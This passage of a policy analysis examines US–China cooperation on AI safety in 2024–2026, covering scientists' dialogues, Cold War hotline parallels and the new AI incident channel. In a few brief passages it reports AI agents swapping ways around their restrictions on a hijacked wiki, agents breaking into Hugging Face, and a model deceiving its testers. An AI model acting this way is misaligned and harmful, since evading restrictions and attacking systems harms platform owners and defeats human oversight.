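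Companies did slightly more. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, people from the Chinese companies Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), ByteDance and RealAI have signed IDAIS statements. At a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu and 15 other companies also promised to publish limits beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. But the British and South Korean governments organized that promise, which let each company choose its own limits. In December 2025 the research organization METR listed twelve companies that had published such a policy, and Zhipu was not among them.

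Concordia AI, a social enterprise registered in Beijing, works to keep the two countries' researchers in touch between meetings. Its founder, Brian Tse, is a former affiliate of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. Concordia AI has written reports with the Carnegie Endowment in Washington and ran the safety forum at China's main AI conference in 2024 and 2025, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). In Seoul, it urged governments to draw on the Beijing red lines. Pugwash had no comparable Soviet partner, because the Soviet Academy of Sciences belonged to the state.

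### The talks on military AI

The Brookings Institution and CISS, the security centre at Tsinghua, have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Private foundations fund it. At the fourteenth round, held in Munich in February 2026, over 40 people discussed what "loss of control" means, how to rank AI risks and how non-state groups might misuse AI, according to the centre's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI"* (2026).

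In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), several participants explained how the dialogue works. The teams published nothing for the first few years. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how it thought AI systems could fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thinks these memos were among the most useful things the teams did. If each side believes that the other doesn't understand the dangers, it expects the other to rush unsafe systems into service and is tempted to do the same. The memos showed that at least the participating experts on both sides understood the dangers.

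The teams also played war games in which an AI system caused an accident. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of them, made sure nobody could tell which country was responsible, and sometimes put Americans and Chinese on the same team. In 2024 the two sides published a glossary of AI terms. It gives the American and Chinese definitions side by side, so officials can see where the same word means different things.

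In a separate series of talks, the Americans took a while to realize that the Chinese defined lethal autonomous weapons differently, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told DefenseScoop (*Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, 2024). In one exercise, an AI weapon killed a pilot from the other country by mistake. The players quickly saw that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the country responsible could show how it had tested the weapon. They went on to draft standards for testing such weapons and investigating accidents. The talks could be tense. A Chinese participant once proposed a "75% safety level" and, when the Americans objected, asked, perhaps as a joke, whether the cost was one dead American.

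### Do they have what Pugwash had?

Technical authority, access to leaders, a clear understanding of what was secret and repeated meetings all seem to have helped the Cold War networks. The AI networks are strong on repeated meetings but weaker on the other three.

Bengio and Hinton helped invent the methods behind today's models, so they have at least as much scientific standing as the Pugwash physicists. But neither runs a company that builds frontier models. The nearest AI equivalent to Jack Ruina, who had a Pentagon background, would be someone who had led model training at OpenAI or DeepSeek. Shanahan comes close to Ruina on the military side, and Meserole now directs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. But OpenAI's own engineers probably know far more than either of them about why the company's agents attacked Hugging Face.

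The Chinese scientists probably have better access to their leaders than the Western ones do to theirs. Xi Jinping wrote to Yao in June 2024 to praise his work. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who took part in the Beijing and Venice meetings, chairs a government committee on AI governance. Concern about AI safety began with a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s and gained legitimacy when prominent Chinese figures joined international forums such as the 2023 Bletchley Park summit (Carnegie Endowment 2025). This process led to a Chinese association for AI safety in 2025. It resembles Evangelista's account of the Soviet Union, where outside contacts strengthened insiders who already held similar views.

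On the American side, Colin Kahl, who leads the Brookings team, was President Biden's undersecretary of defense for policy. Participants in Shanahan's series met Pentagon officials before and after their session in Thailand. Connections like these become much less useful when the other party takes office. Bengio and Hinton live in Canada rather than the United States. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman of the American team makes the modest claim that outsiders can explore ideas for officials, who lack the time for a hundred hours of discussion, and that governments can disown the results.

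State influence makes the Chinese experts more useful as messengers but less reliable as independent sources, as it did with Soviet experts. An American participant in Shanahan's series assumed somebody at every meeting was collecting information on him and his colleagues. He didn't mind, because he thought an intelligence report would get their message to Beijing faster.

Secrecy is a bigger problem than it was for Pugwash, even though far more AI research is public. The law determined what American physicists could not discuss, but an AI engineer's employer decides what is secret and may change the rules when a competitor catches up. The secrets also cover more of what safety experts need to discuss. A physicist could explain why missile defence was destabilizing without revealing how to build an interceptor, whereas an engineer can hardly explain why a model deceived its testers without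 saying how the company trained it. The Chinese company DeepSeek has been more open about training than its main American competitors, publishing a detailed account of how it trained R1, but the details that matter most are usually those of a company's next model.

The AI networks' greatest strength is continuity. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue held fourteen rounds in a little over six years, or about one every six months, and the five IDAIS meetings were seven or eight months apart on average. Participants also visit each other between meetings. A month before the London meeting, the head of the Safe AI Forum, which organizes IDAIS, took a delegation to Yao's college at Tsinghua, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). However, AI changes much faster than missile defence did, and two or three new frontier models can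 appear between rounds.

### What keeps researchers apart

Both governments have made contact harder. In 2020 President Trump barred graduate students and researchers with links to Chinese institutions that support "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of using civilian technology for the armed forces. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department's China Initiative investigated academics for hiding Chinese ties, but several of the best-known cases collapsed. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, published in 2023, 72 percent said they did not feel safe as researchers and 65 percent worried about working with China. Many of the people best placed to connect the two countries therefore have particular reason to avoid doing so.

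American policy has also been erratic. In May 2025 the State Department said it would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Three months later Trump said 600,000 of them would be welcome. The two countries renewed their 1979 agreement on scientific cooperation in December 2024, but the new version leaves out critical and emerging technologies such as AI.

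China also restricts travel. Early in 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. Other reports said that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely because the company held their passports. Organizers have adapted by meeting outside the United States. IDAIS has never met there, and the Brookings and Tsinghua teams prefer third countries. Moving the meetings helps a few dozen invited experts, but not doctoral students who want to spend a year in the other country's laboratories.

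Research security rules add to the caution. Universities may expect an academic to check whether a foreign partner has military links and whether the partner's institution is on a sanctions list. Few of these procedures consider which technology the project involves, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues. Joint work on testing AI models for biased answers can therefore attract the same suspicion as joint work on cyberattacks, although it is much less risky.

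### Did research cooperation grow while policy cooperation failed?

Yaqi Li, a recent graduate in international relations, thinks research cooperation on AI governance intensified during these years while policy cooperation between the governments collapsed. Li makes this argument in a prize-winning student essay for China Focus, a blog at the University of California, San Diego. Climate cooperation depended on presidents and shrank when they lost interest. Foundations paid for the AI dialogues, so a change of president could not cut off the money.

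The dialogues survived. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams held three rounds between January 2025 and February 2026, when the governments had no official talks on AI. In 2025, 88 researchers from 11 countries signed the Singapore Consensus, a joint list of priorities for AI safety research. Most of this output consists of definitions and recommendations, so Li's term for it, "the joint production of technical knowledge", would better describe running experiments together. The NeurIPS figures show no similar growth in joint papers, but they cover all AI research, so growth in a small field like governance might not show up in them.

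The other half of Li's claim, that the two governments might never set up a framework for AI cooperation under Trump, is out of date. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start official talks. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that the governments had not held such talks for more than two years.

Li's more lasting point is that the network's independence has a drawback, because in Washington the people who attend the dialogues are largely separate from those who advise Congress on competition with China. For example, there is no procedure for adding the Brookings–Tsinghua definitions to the American government's technical standards. Li proposes liaison officers between the dialogues and each country's standards body, which would be inexpensive and would not need a treaty. Judging by the Cold War networks, recruiting people the current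 administration already trusts would also help.

### Can anyone trace an idea to an official text?

The best candidate for an idea that such ties passed to governments is the principle that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In April 2024, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that the American and Chinese teams agreed on it. Biden and Xi endorsed it seven months later, and Kahl told a Brookings audience in January 2025 that his team was proud of this.

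The order of events fits, but the idea was older. In October 2022 the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review had already committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons. Kahl, then the Pentagon's head of policy, ran the office responsible for the review. The principle may therefore have come to the dialogue from the government, at least on the American side.

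The dialogue could still have made the principle easier for Beijing to accept. Xi agreed only after months of resistance, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024). Chinese officials may have listened when their own experts said the commitment was harmless. But Concordia AI, which has reason to value unofficial talks, credits the official meeting in Geneva in May 2024. Without Chinese records, one can conclude only that the dialogue probably made agreement easier.

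A participant in Shanahan's series told DefenseScoop that without unofficial talks, AI would probably not have been on the agenda when Biden and Xi met in November 2023, because officials first had to become comfortable with such a complicated subject. The claim is plausible, and he described how it happened, with former officials briefing old colleagues over a beer. But he spoke anonymously and was crediting his own work. The presidents also had other reasons to discuss AI, since ChatGPT had come out a year earlier and the Bletchley Park summit had taken place two weeks before.

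Nine rounds of unofficial talks do not seem to have prepared both governments well for the Geneva talks. Ryan Hass, who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, calls the Geneva talks "shambolic" because the two delegations arrived with different ideas of what the meeting was for.

The wording Chinese officials used in 2026 is even harder to trace. Xi has called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for early warning systems, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The Chinese account of the September summit, which Lonergan quotes, says that "AI must be kept under human control". Both passages sound like the scientists' statements, but a Chinese government committee wrote in 2021, two years before IDAIS first met, that AI should always remain under human control. Xue Lan chaired that committee, so he may have brought official language into the dialogues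 as well as taking ideas from them.

The incident channel resembles the emergency planning that scientists proposed in Venice. However, the agents' attack on Hugging Face two months before the summit gave both governments a more obvious reason to want such a channel, and VOA cites the attack as an example of the danger.

Influence is easier to trace when an idea is specific, like the sealed seismic stations that Khrushchev took up three months after the Pugwash proposal. A general phrase like "human control" could have come from almost anywhere. The governments have yet to define an AI incident, and the Brookings and Tsinghua teams have been working on what counts as loss of control. An official definition that repeated an unusual distinction from their work would be much better evidence of influence than anything available so far.

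## What gives the two governments reason to cooperate anyway?

Scientists can tell two governments what to agree on, but each government must also expect to gain from agreeing. Neither needs to trust the other. For example, the United States told Moscow about locks for nuclear weapons for its own safety.

### Accidents that cross borders

An AI accident in one country can hurt the other directly, if an agent breaks into foreign computers, or indirectly, through trade. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, cite two other scholars' warning that a cyberattack shutting down much of China's manufacturing would affect the world about as badly as the COVID pandemic. Agents already cross borders. Khalid (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, reports that in spring 2026 OpenAI's agents took over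 an abandoned German software wiki and posted on it about 18,000 times, swapping ways around their restrictions. Neither this incident nor the later break-in at Hugging Face involved a Chinese model or laboratory. American companies may just disclose more of these incidents, but Beijing still has reason to care how carefully they test their agents.

Shared vulnerability can make it worthwhile to help a rival. Suppose an accident with a Chinese system would cost China $70 billion and the United States $30 billion, and a precaution costing $8 billion would make it 10 percentage points less likely. The precaution would save China $7 billion on average, so China won't pay for it, even though it would save the two countries $10 billion combined. If American advice cut the cost to $6 billion, China would take the precaution and gain $1 billion. The United States would gain $3 billion just by giving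 advice. Because it gains more than China in this example, even a US official preoccupied with relative gains could approve. There seems to be room for such advice. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites Concordia AI's finding that only five of China's ten leading developers reported safety test results with any model they released over the past year.

This argument covers only some kinds of safety. Americans gain if a Chinese AI agent stays inside its test environment, but they gain little if a Chinese cyberweapon gets better at hitting exactly the targets its operators choose, though an engineer might call that weapon safer too.

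### Common enemies and few competitors

In May 2026 Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Avcioglu 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). But they don't fear all the same groups. Kyle Chan thinks Beijing worries more about AI sparking a mass movement against the Communist Party than about machines escaping control (The Week, *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*). China's spy chief has warned of AI-driven "cognitive" warfare (Brown 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). Both governments would want to stop a gang that attacks hospitals, but the US might sympathize with a dissident group that uses AI to spread its message. So negotiators would do better to list forbidden acts than forbidden groups.

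Cooperation is also easier because so few countries build frontier models. Two governments have only one relationship to manage, compared with nearly 18,000 pairs of countries in a treaty with 190 members. However, concern about relative gains is strongest when there are only two competitors. Other countries will also eventually copy what these two have built, so an agreement between them would mainly gain time.

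Extra time helps if defenders use it to fix weaknesses. In spring 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model that proved unusually good at finding flaws in software. Meanwhile, the US Treasury worked with the country's 11 largest banks to repair their systems, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*.

### How the Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline

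*The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces the idea of a direct line between Washington and Moscow to Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin, who suggested it to American officials in 1958, four years before the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev and Kennedy both showed interest in 1960. A crisis over Berlin in 1961 revived the idea in the State Department, but nothing came of it. By the summer of 1962 each government had formally proposed better communication between leaders, but only as part of a plan for general disarmament. The Soviet proposal could not be separated from the rest of the Soviet plan, according to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history published by the Federation of American Scientists.

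In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two leaders bargained largely by letter while their forces prepared for war. Washington took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters. The Soviet ambassador later recalled that he sent his coded cables through Western Union, which sent a messenger by bicycle to collect them.

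On 12 December 1962 the United States proposed a short list of measures that governments could adopt separately, including a direct communications line. On 20 June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to set up the line. The Cuban missile crisis had persuaded them to adopt one inexpensive, useful measure from two disarmament plans that were making no progress.

The hotline was a teletype link, which printed written messages at each end, not the red telephone shown in films. Its designers feared that leaders speaking by telephone might lose their tempers or be mistranslated. Each side wrote in its own language. Under the agreement, whose text FAS reproduces, the two governments gave each other printers, and Moscow bought encoding machines from Washington. Each prepared the coding tapes for its own messages, so neither had to reveal the codes it used elsewhere.

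The American paper of December 1962 argued that there was no need to list in advance every situation in which leaders might use the line. An AI channel could take the same approach to urgent calls and keep a strict definition of an incident for routine reports.

### What leaders used the hotline for

Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes in which leaders used the hotline during the Cold War. The first was the war of June 1967 between Israel and its Arab neighbours, some of them Soviet allies. Neither Kosygin nor President Johnson used the hotline in the three weeks before the war, when it might have helped prevent the fighting. Once the war began, they exchanged 19 messages in six days.

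On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty. Johnson used the hotline as its designers had intended, to explain why American aircraft were heading for the area, and Kosygin passed the news to Egypt. Two days later Kosygin used the line to threaten action, "including military", if Israel did not stop fighting. Johnson answered without making a threat, and the fighting ended that day.

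Simon and Simon conclude that the hotline was a poor channel for negotiation, partly because diplomats and intelligence officers could not keep up with it. On 10 June a Soviet intelligence officer had lunch with an American official to find out how Washington would react if Moscow intervened, but by then the leaders had largely settled the matter. A hotline for AI incidents could make this problem worse, because leaders may exchange messages within minutes while engineers need days to work out what an AI agent has done.

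A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that Washington said was used for spying, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### Did the incidents of 2026 play the same part?

The AI channel has a broadly similar history:

| Stage | Hotline | AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Early interest | 1958–61 | November 2023, when Xi appeared to favour an emergency line |
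| Talks that led nowhere | 1962, in the disarmament negotiations | May 2024, in Geneva |
| Alarm | October 1962, Cuba | Spring 2026, Mythos; July 2026, the Hugging Face break-in |
| Separate American proposal | December 1962 | September 2026 |
| Agreement to set it up | June 1963 | September 2026 |

The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reported in May that officials were already exploring an emergency channel because Mythos had alarmed both governments, so the break-in cannot have started the process. The officials were responding to what the model could do, before any accident had forced them to act.

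During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow were confronting each other, and slow messages added to the danger. In the July 2026 incident, however, an American company's agents attacked a platform based in New York, so Washington had no urgent need to reach Beijing. Beijing may have had its own shock. Bessent told Axios that the Chinese model Kimi had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, which "made the Chinese realize that this is a very powerful technology". This is weak evidence, because he was describing the other side's thinking while promoting his own proposal.

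A general improvement in relations could also explain the agreement. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that at the same summit the leaders extended their trade truce and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, neither of which required an AI incident.

Better evidence may emerge, such as records showing that one government rejected the channel in June and accepted the same terms in September. Signs that Chinese officials raised the subject of runaway agents themselves would also help, because in Geneva they had dismissed it as academic and turned to export controls. The strongest evidence would be new limits or duties that the governments accept for themselves. After the Cuban missile crisis, the superpowers gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere within two months of signing the hotline agreement. If the 2026 incidents changed minds as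 much, both governments should start accepting duties they had previously refused, such as making companies report accidents that the other country needs to know about. For now, the July incident seems likely to have sped up an agreement that Mythos had already made possible.

Waiting for a worse crisis would be risky, since it might leave no time to set up a communication channel. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) want Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking before a crisis happens.

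### How trade helps, and how it can be a weapon

The American and Soviet economies had few ties. Even in 1989, a good year, their trade in goods came to about $5 billion. American trade in goods with China came to about $580 billion in 2024, more than 40 times as much after inflation. Trade on this scale gives the American and Chinese governments a stake in each other's factories and banks that the American and Soviet governments never had.

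The leaders also meet more often. After the 1967 war, Johnson suggested yearly summits, and Kosygin declined because Johnson could always use the hotline. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and expected to meet again in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Frequent summits give officials deadlines and let leaders return to a problem while their staffs still remember it.

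But a government can also cut off something its rival needs, a tactic the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call "weaponized interdependence". Washington restricts sales of advanced chips to China. In 2025 China responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars and missiles. In June 2026 Bessent threatened retaliation against any attempt to "weaponise supply chains" (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Each cut-off also gives the targeted country a reason to find other suppliers, which gradually erodes the dependence that was supposed to keep relations stable.

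AI talks can get caught up in these disputes. American officials had hoped for a separate round on AI before the September summit, but after delays they had to fit it into trade negotiations, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). Bessent's proposal for an alert system left out chip controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). This kept the proposal out of the most bitter dispute, but chip controls were also the subject the Chinese delegation had wanted to discuss in Geneva. The Korea Times argues that the two governments should keep AI safety separate from economic rivalry. They can probably do this for warnings, because a government that withheld a warning over a tariff would give the other a reason to do the same. Limits on frontier models, however, affect the economy too much to be kept separate from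 that rivalry.

### The case against cooperating

The American lead, which Trump puts at a year or more, gives opponents of cooperation a serious argument. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", he said after the September summit. A lead can help safety as well as power. A country 12 months ahead could spend six months testing a dangerous model and still release it first. If joint work cut the lead to four months, the same tests would leave the country two months behind and tempted to skip them. Bessent also told Congress that it matters whether "the good guys or the bad guys" have the technology (Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*).

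But a lead makes Americans safer only if they use it for safety, and Trump said on the same occasion that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". A lead also doesn't protect them from a Chinese model that is a year behind but good enough to attack a hospital. Brundage and Werner argue that export controls only postpone the day China has very powerful AI. The objection is sound against sharing methods that would help China catch up and against limits that would hold back only the leader, but not against a warning line, which gives away almost none of the lead.

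Critics also suspect that safety talks are a way to slow a rival down. Representative Kat Cammack, quoted by The Week, says Beijing would be "perfectly happy to watch Washington scare America into slowing itself down". Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials, in turn, naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

Both suspicions could be justified, depending on the agreement. A cap on model capability would let China catch up while American companies waited, whereas a freeze on computing power would keep China in second place. This objection applies to any serious limit, because negotiators have to choose a form and each form favours one side. So far, though, talking has not stopped the two governments from competing. On 16 November the United States restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and three days later the leaders still met in Shenzhen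 (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

Each government can also use talks to gather information about the other. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials see this as an advantage, because Washington would learn about China's progress and weaknesses. Beijing will presumably anticipate this and tell its delegates to say little. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A warning can be useful without revealing much of it. The recipient must know which computers an AI agent is attacking and how to block it, but not how the developer trained the model. The risk of spying is therefore a reason to restrict what the two sides exchange and to avoid only the most sensitive subjects altogether.

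The danger of false confidence is harder to answer. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a serious AI accident in China within a year, and the channel would carry news of 48 percent of such accidents, as in the earlier example. After a year without a warning, the official should still put the chance that an accident happened at 34 percent. Anyone who took the silence as proof of safety and cut spending on cyberdefence would have been better off without the channel.

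The hotline did not have this effect, since the superpowers went on building missiles and watching each other closely. But a joint promise to keep AI under human control is easier to mistake for actual control than the hotline was for disarmament, especially if the promise doesn't require either government to do anything. Regular drills would at least show whether the channel works. Governments would still need defences against unreported accidents, and Bessent himself told Axios that the United States should "start worrying more about resilience and defense".

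## What have the United States and China agreed so far, and what held them back?

The incident channel is the two governments' most concrete agreement so far. By early December 2026 they had also promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons and had started a dialogue on AI. They had not agreed to limit anything either country builds.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to them at a summit near San Francisco. According to the Chinese account, reproduced in the newsletter Geopolitechs, Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the meeting with Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council. China also sent officials from its science and industry ministries, its economic planning agency, its internet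 regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

Both delegations acknowledged that AI brings opportunities and risks, as Zhang (2024) reported in China Daily. They issued no joint statement, and no second round followed.

The two governments seem to have wanted different things from the Geneva talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw them as a way to steady the whole relationship, like earlier talks on climate, while Washington wanted a specialized channel for managing risk. The Chinese side also asked for the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI and protested against American technology restrictions, according to Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander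 (2026) conclude from Geneva that each delegation should pair senior officials with technical experts.

Biden and Xi met again in November 2024, in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise is one sentence long, and neither government explained how it would show that it was complying. But both governments included the promise in their published summaries of the meeting, so neither can easily deny having made it.

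### A new dialogue under Trump

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and he and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Beijing confirmed the plan soon afterwards. Both countries worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing the technology, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Four months later, the leaders had signed nothing on AI, and the American chips licensed for sale to China were still not reaching buyers there, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

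On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the first session had taken place. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) connects the session with a meeting in New York that week between Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier. Trade negotiators had thus taken over from the diplomats and security officials who ran the Geneva talks. Bessent and He already knew each other and had direct access to their presidents, which the Geneva delegations lacked. But neither is a technical expert, and they were also bargaining over tariffs.

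### Two versions of the Washington agreement

On the morning of his September summit with Xi, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. The next day his administration announced the dialogue and the incident channel.

The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own statement on 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

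| Subject | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

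*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also claimed the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese statement used the ordinary term throughout. The difference will probably have little practical effect, because the administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. Researchers normally reserve the word for a system far more capable than any person, and on that reading the American version would not cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The statements also set slightly different deadlines, so a session in October would have met only the American one.

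More important, neither version defines an incident, names the offices at each end or obliges a government to send a warning. Berkowitz found it unclear which events would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. The 1963 hotline agreement was much more specific.

Analysts quoted by CBS News thought the summit achieved no breakthrough but valued the working groups it created, because they could keep disputes from escalating. Others called the AI channel the summit's most consequential result, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026). The other results were modest, including a longer tariff truce and a Chinese promise to buy American coal.

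### What did they agree in Shenzhen?

Bessent raised expectations before the next summit. In a speech on 10 November, he said the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Sharing these practices would go well beyond exchanging views. He said they also expected to share practices for keeping human judgment in command of the technology.

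Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails".

The Chinese account confirms neither. Global Times (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The Chinese foreign ministry did not mention any specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Xi's phrase is compatible with Bessent's account because it could cover military AI, but it doesn't commit the Chinese army to anything specific.

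Bessent's own wording also varied. In the remarks quoted by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described three different rules:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

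The three rules would apply differently to a ship's gun that uses AI to shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. The first would forbid the gun to fire on its own. The second might allow it, depending on what "major" means. The third would allow it once a commander had ordered the ship into battle. Centrum.cz raises the same difficulty, asking whether a human could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every attack. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the rule would work or how anyone would monitor it.

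Bessent was at the meeting, so the presidents probably discussed the subject. But an American official's description of what Xi accepted is much weaker evidence than the Lima promise, which China itself published.

The guardrails are even vaguer. Trump had not said what they would contain, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). His announcement was still a change of position, since he had opposed new guardrails only eight weeks earlier. Growing technology outages in the United States, which KJZZ says had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, may have influenced him.

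In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi also agreed to a separate declaration with Vladimir Putin. Its four points cover United Nations reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear risk. The full text, reproduced in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. The leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, a formula Reagan and Gorbachev adopted in 1985 (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026). They also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it.

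The declaration did not announce arms reduction talks, which Trump wants and China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons would have fitted naturally into the fourth point, but the declaration does not include one. Russia, which was not part of the Lima promise, may not have wanted to join it, and the omission is weak evidence of what China was willing to accept.

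### Is the channel working?

The dialogue had met once by the end of September. VOA reported that the next round would probably take place around the Shenzhen summit. Accounts of the summit by AsiaOne, KJZZ and Global Times describe what the leaders said about AI but do not mention a separate session for officials. Officials may have met without publicity, or the two governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange they had promised for November.

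The channel was probably not yet operating when Bessent spoke on 10 November, since he still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. Neither government seems to have announced its opening since then. The 1963 hotline went into service ten weeks after the United States and the Soviet Union signed their agreement, and ten weeks had passed since the agreement on the AI channel by early December. The comparison is a little unfair, because the hotline's negotiators had settled the technical details before they signed.

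It is also unclear who will run the American side of the channel. Bessent proposed it, but his Treasury Department has no obvious staff to judge whether an AI agent has escaped. Another candidate is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI. An intelligence chief would learn of foreign incidents quickly, but Beijing might be reluctant to send him details of its own incidents.

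American companies are not ready to supply a channel with regular information either. In early December they met government officials to discuss how to carry out the September accord on self-policing. The companies promised to set up their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and they want the committee that will oversee the teams to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Even then, the accord will not require them to tell the government about an accident.

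Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami in mid-December. According to AsiaOne, they are expected to use that meeting to settle tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which will leave limited time for AI. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, takes over the G20 presidency in Miami and wants its members to agree to a pact on AI standards in Manchester in November 2027. He would need American and Chinese consent, and will probably start with private talks rather than make a substantial proposal in Miami (Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico).

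### The chip rule of 16 November

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Export controls had mainly restricted shipments of such chips to China, but a Chinese developer could still rent them in a data centre outside China and train a model over the internet. The new rule is meant to prevent much of this remote use.

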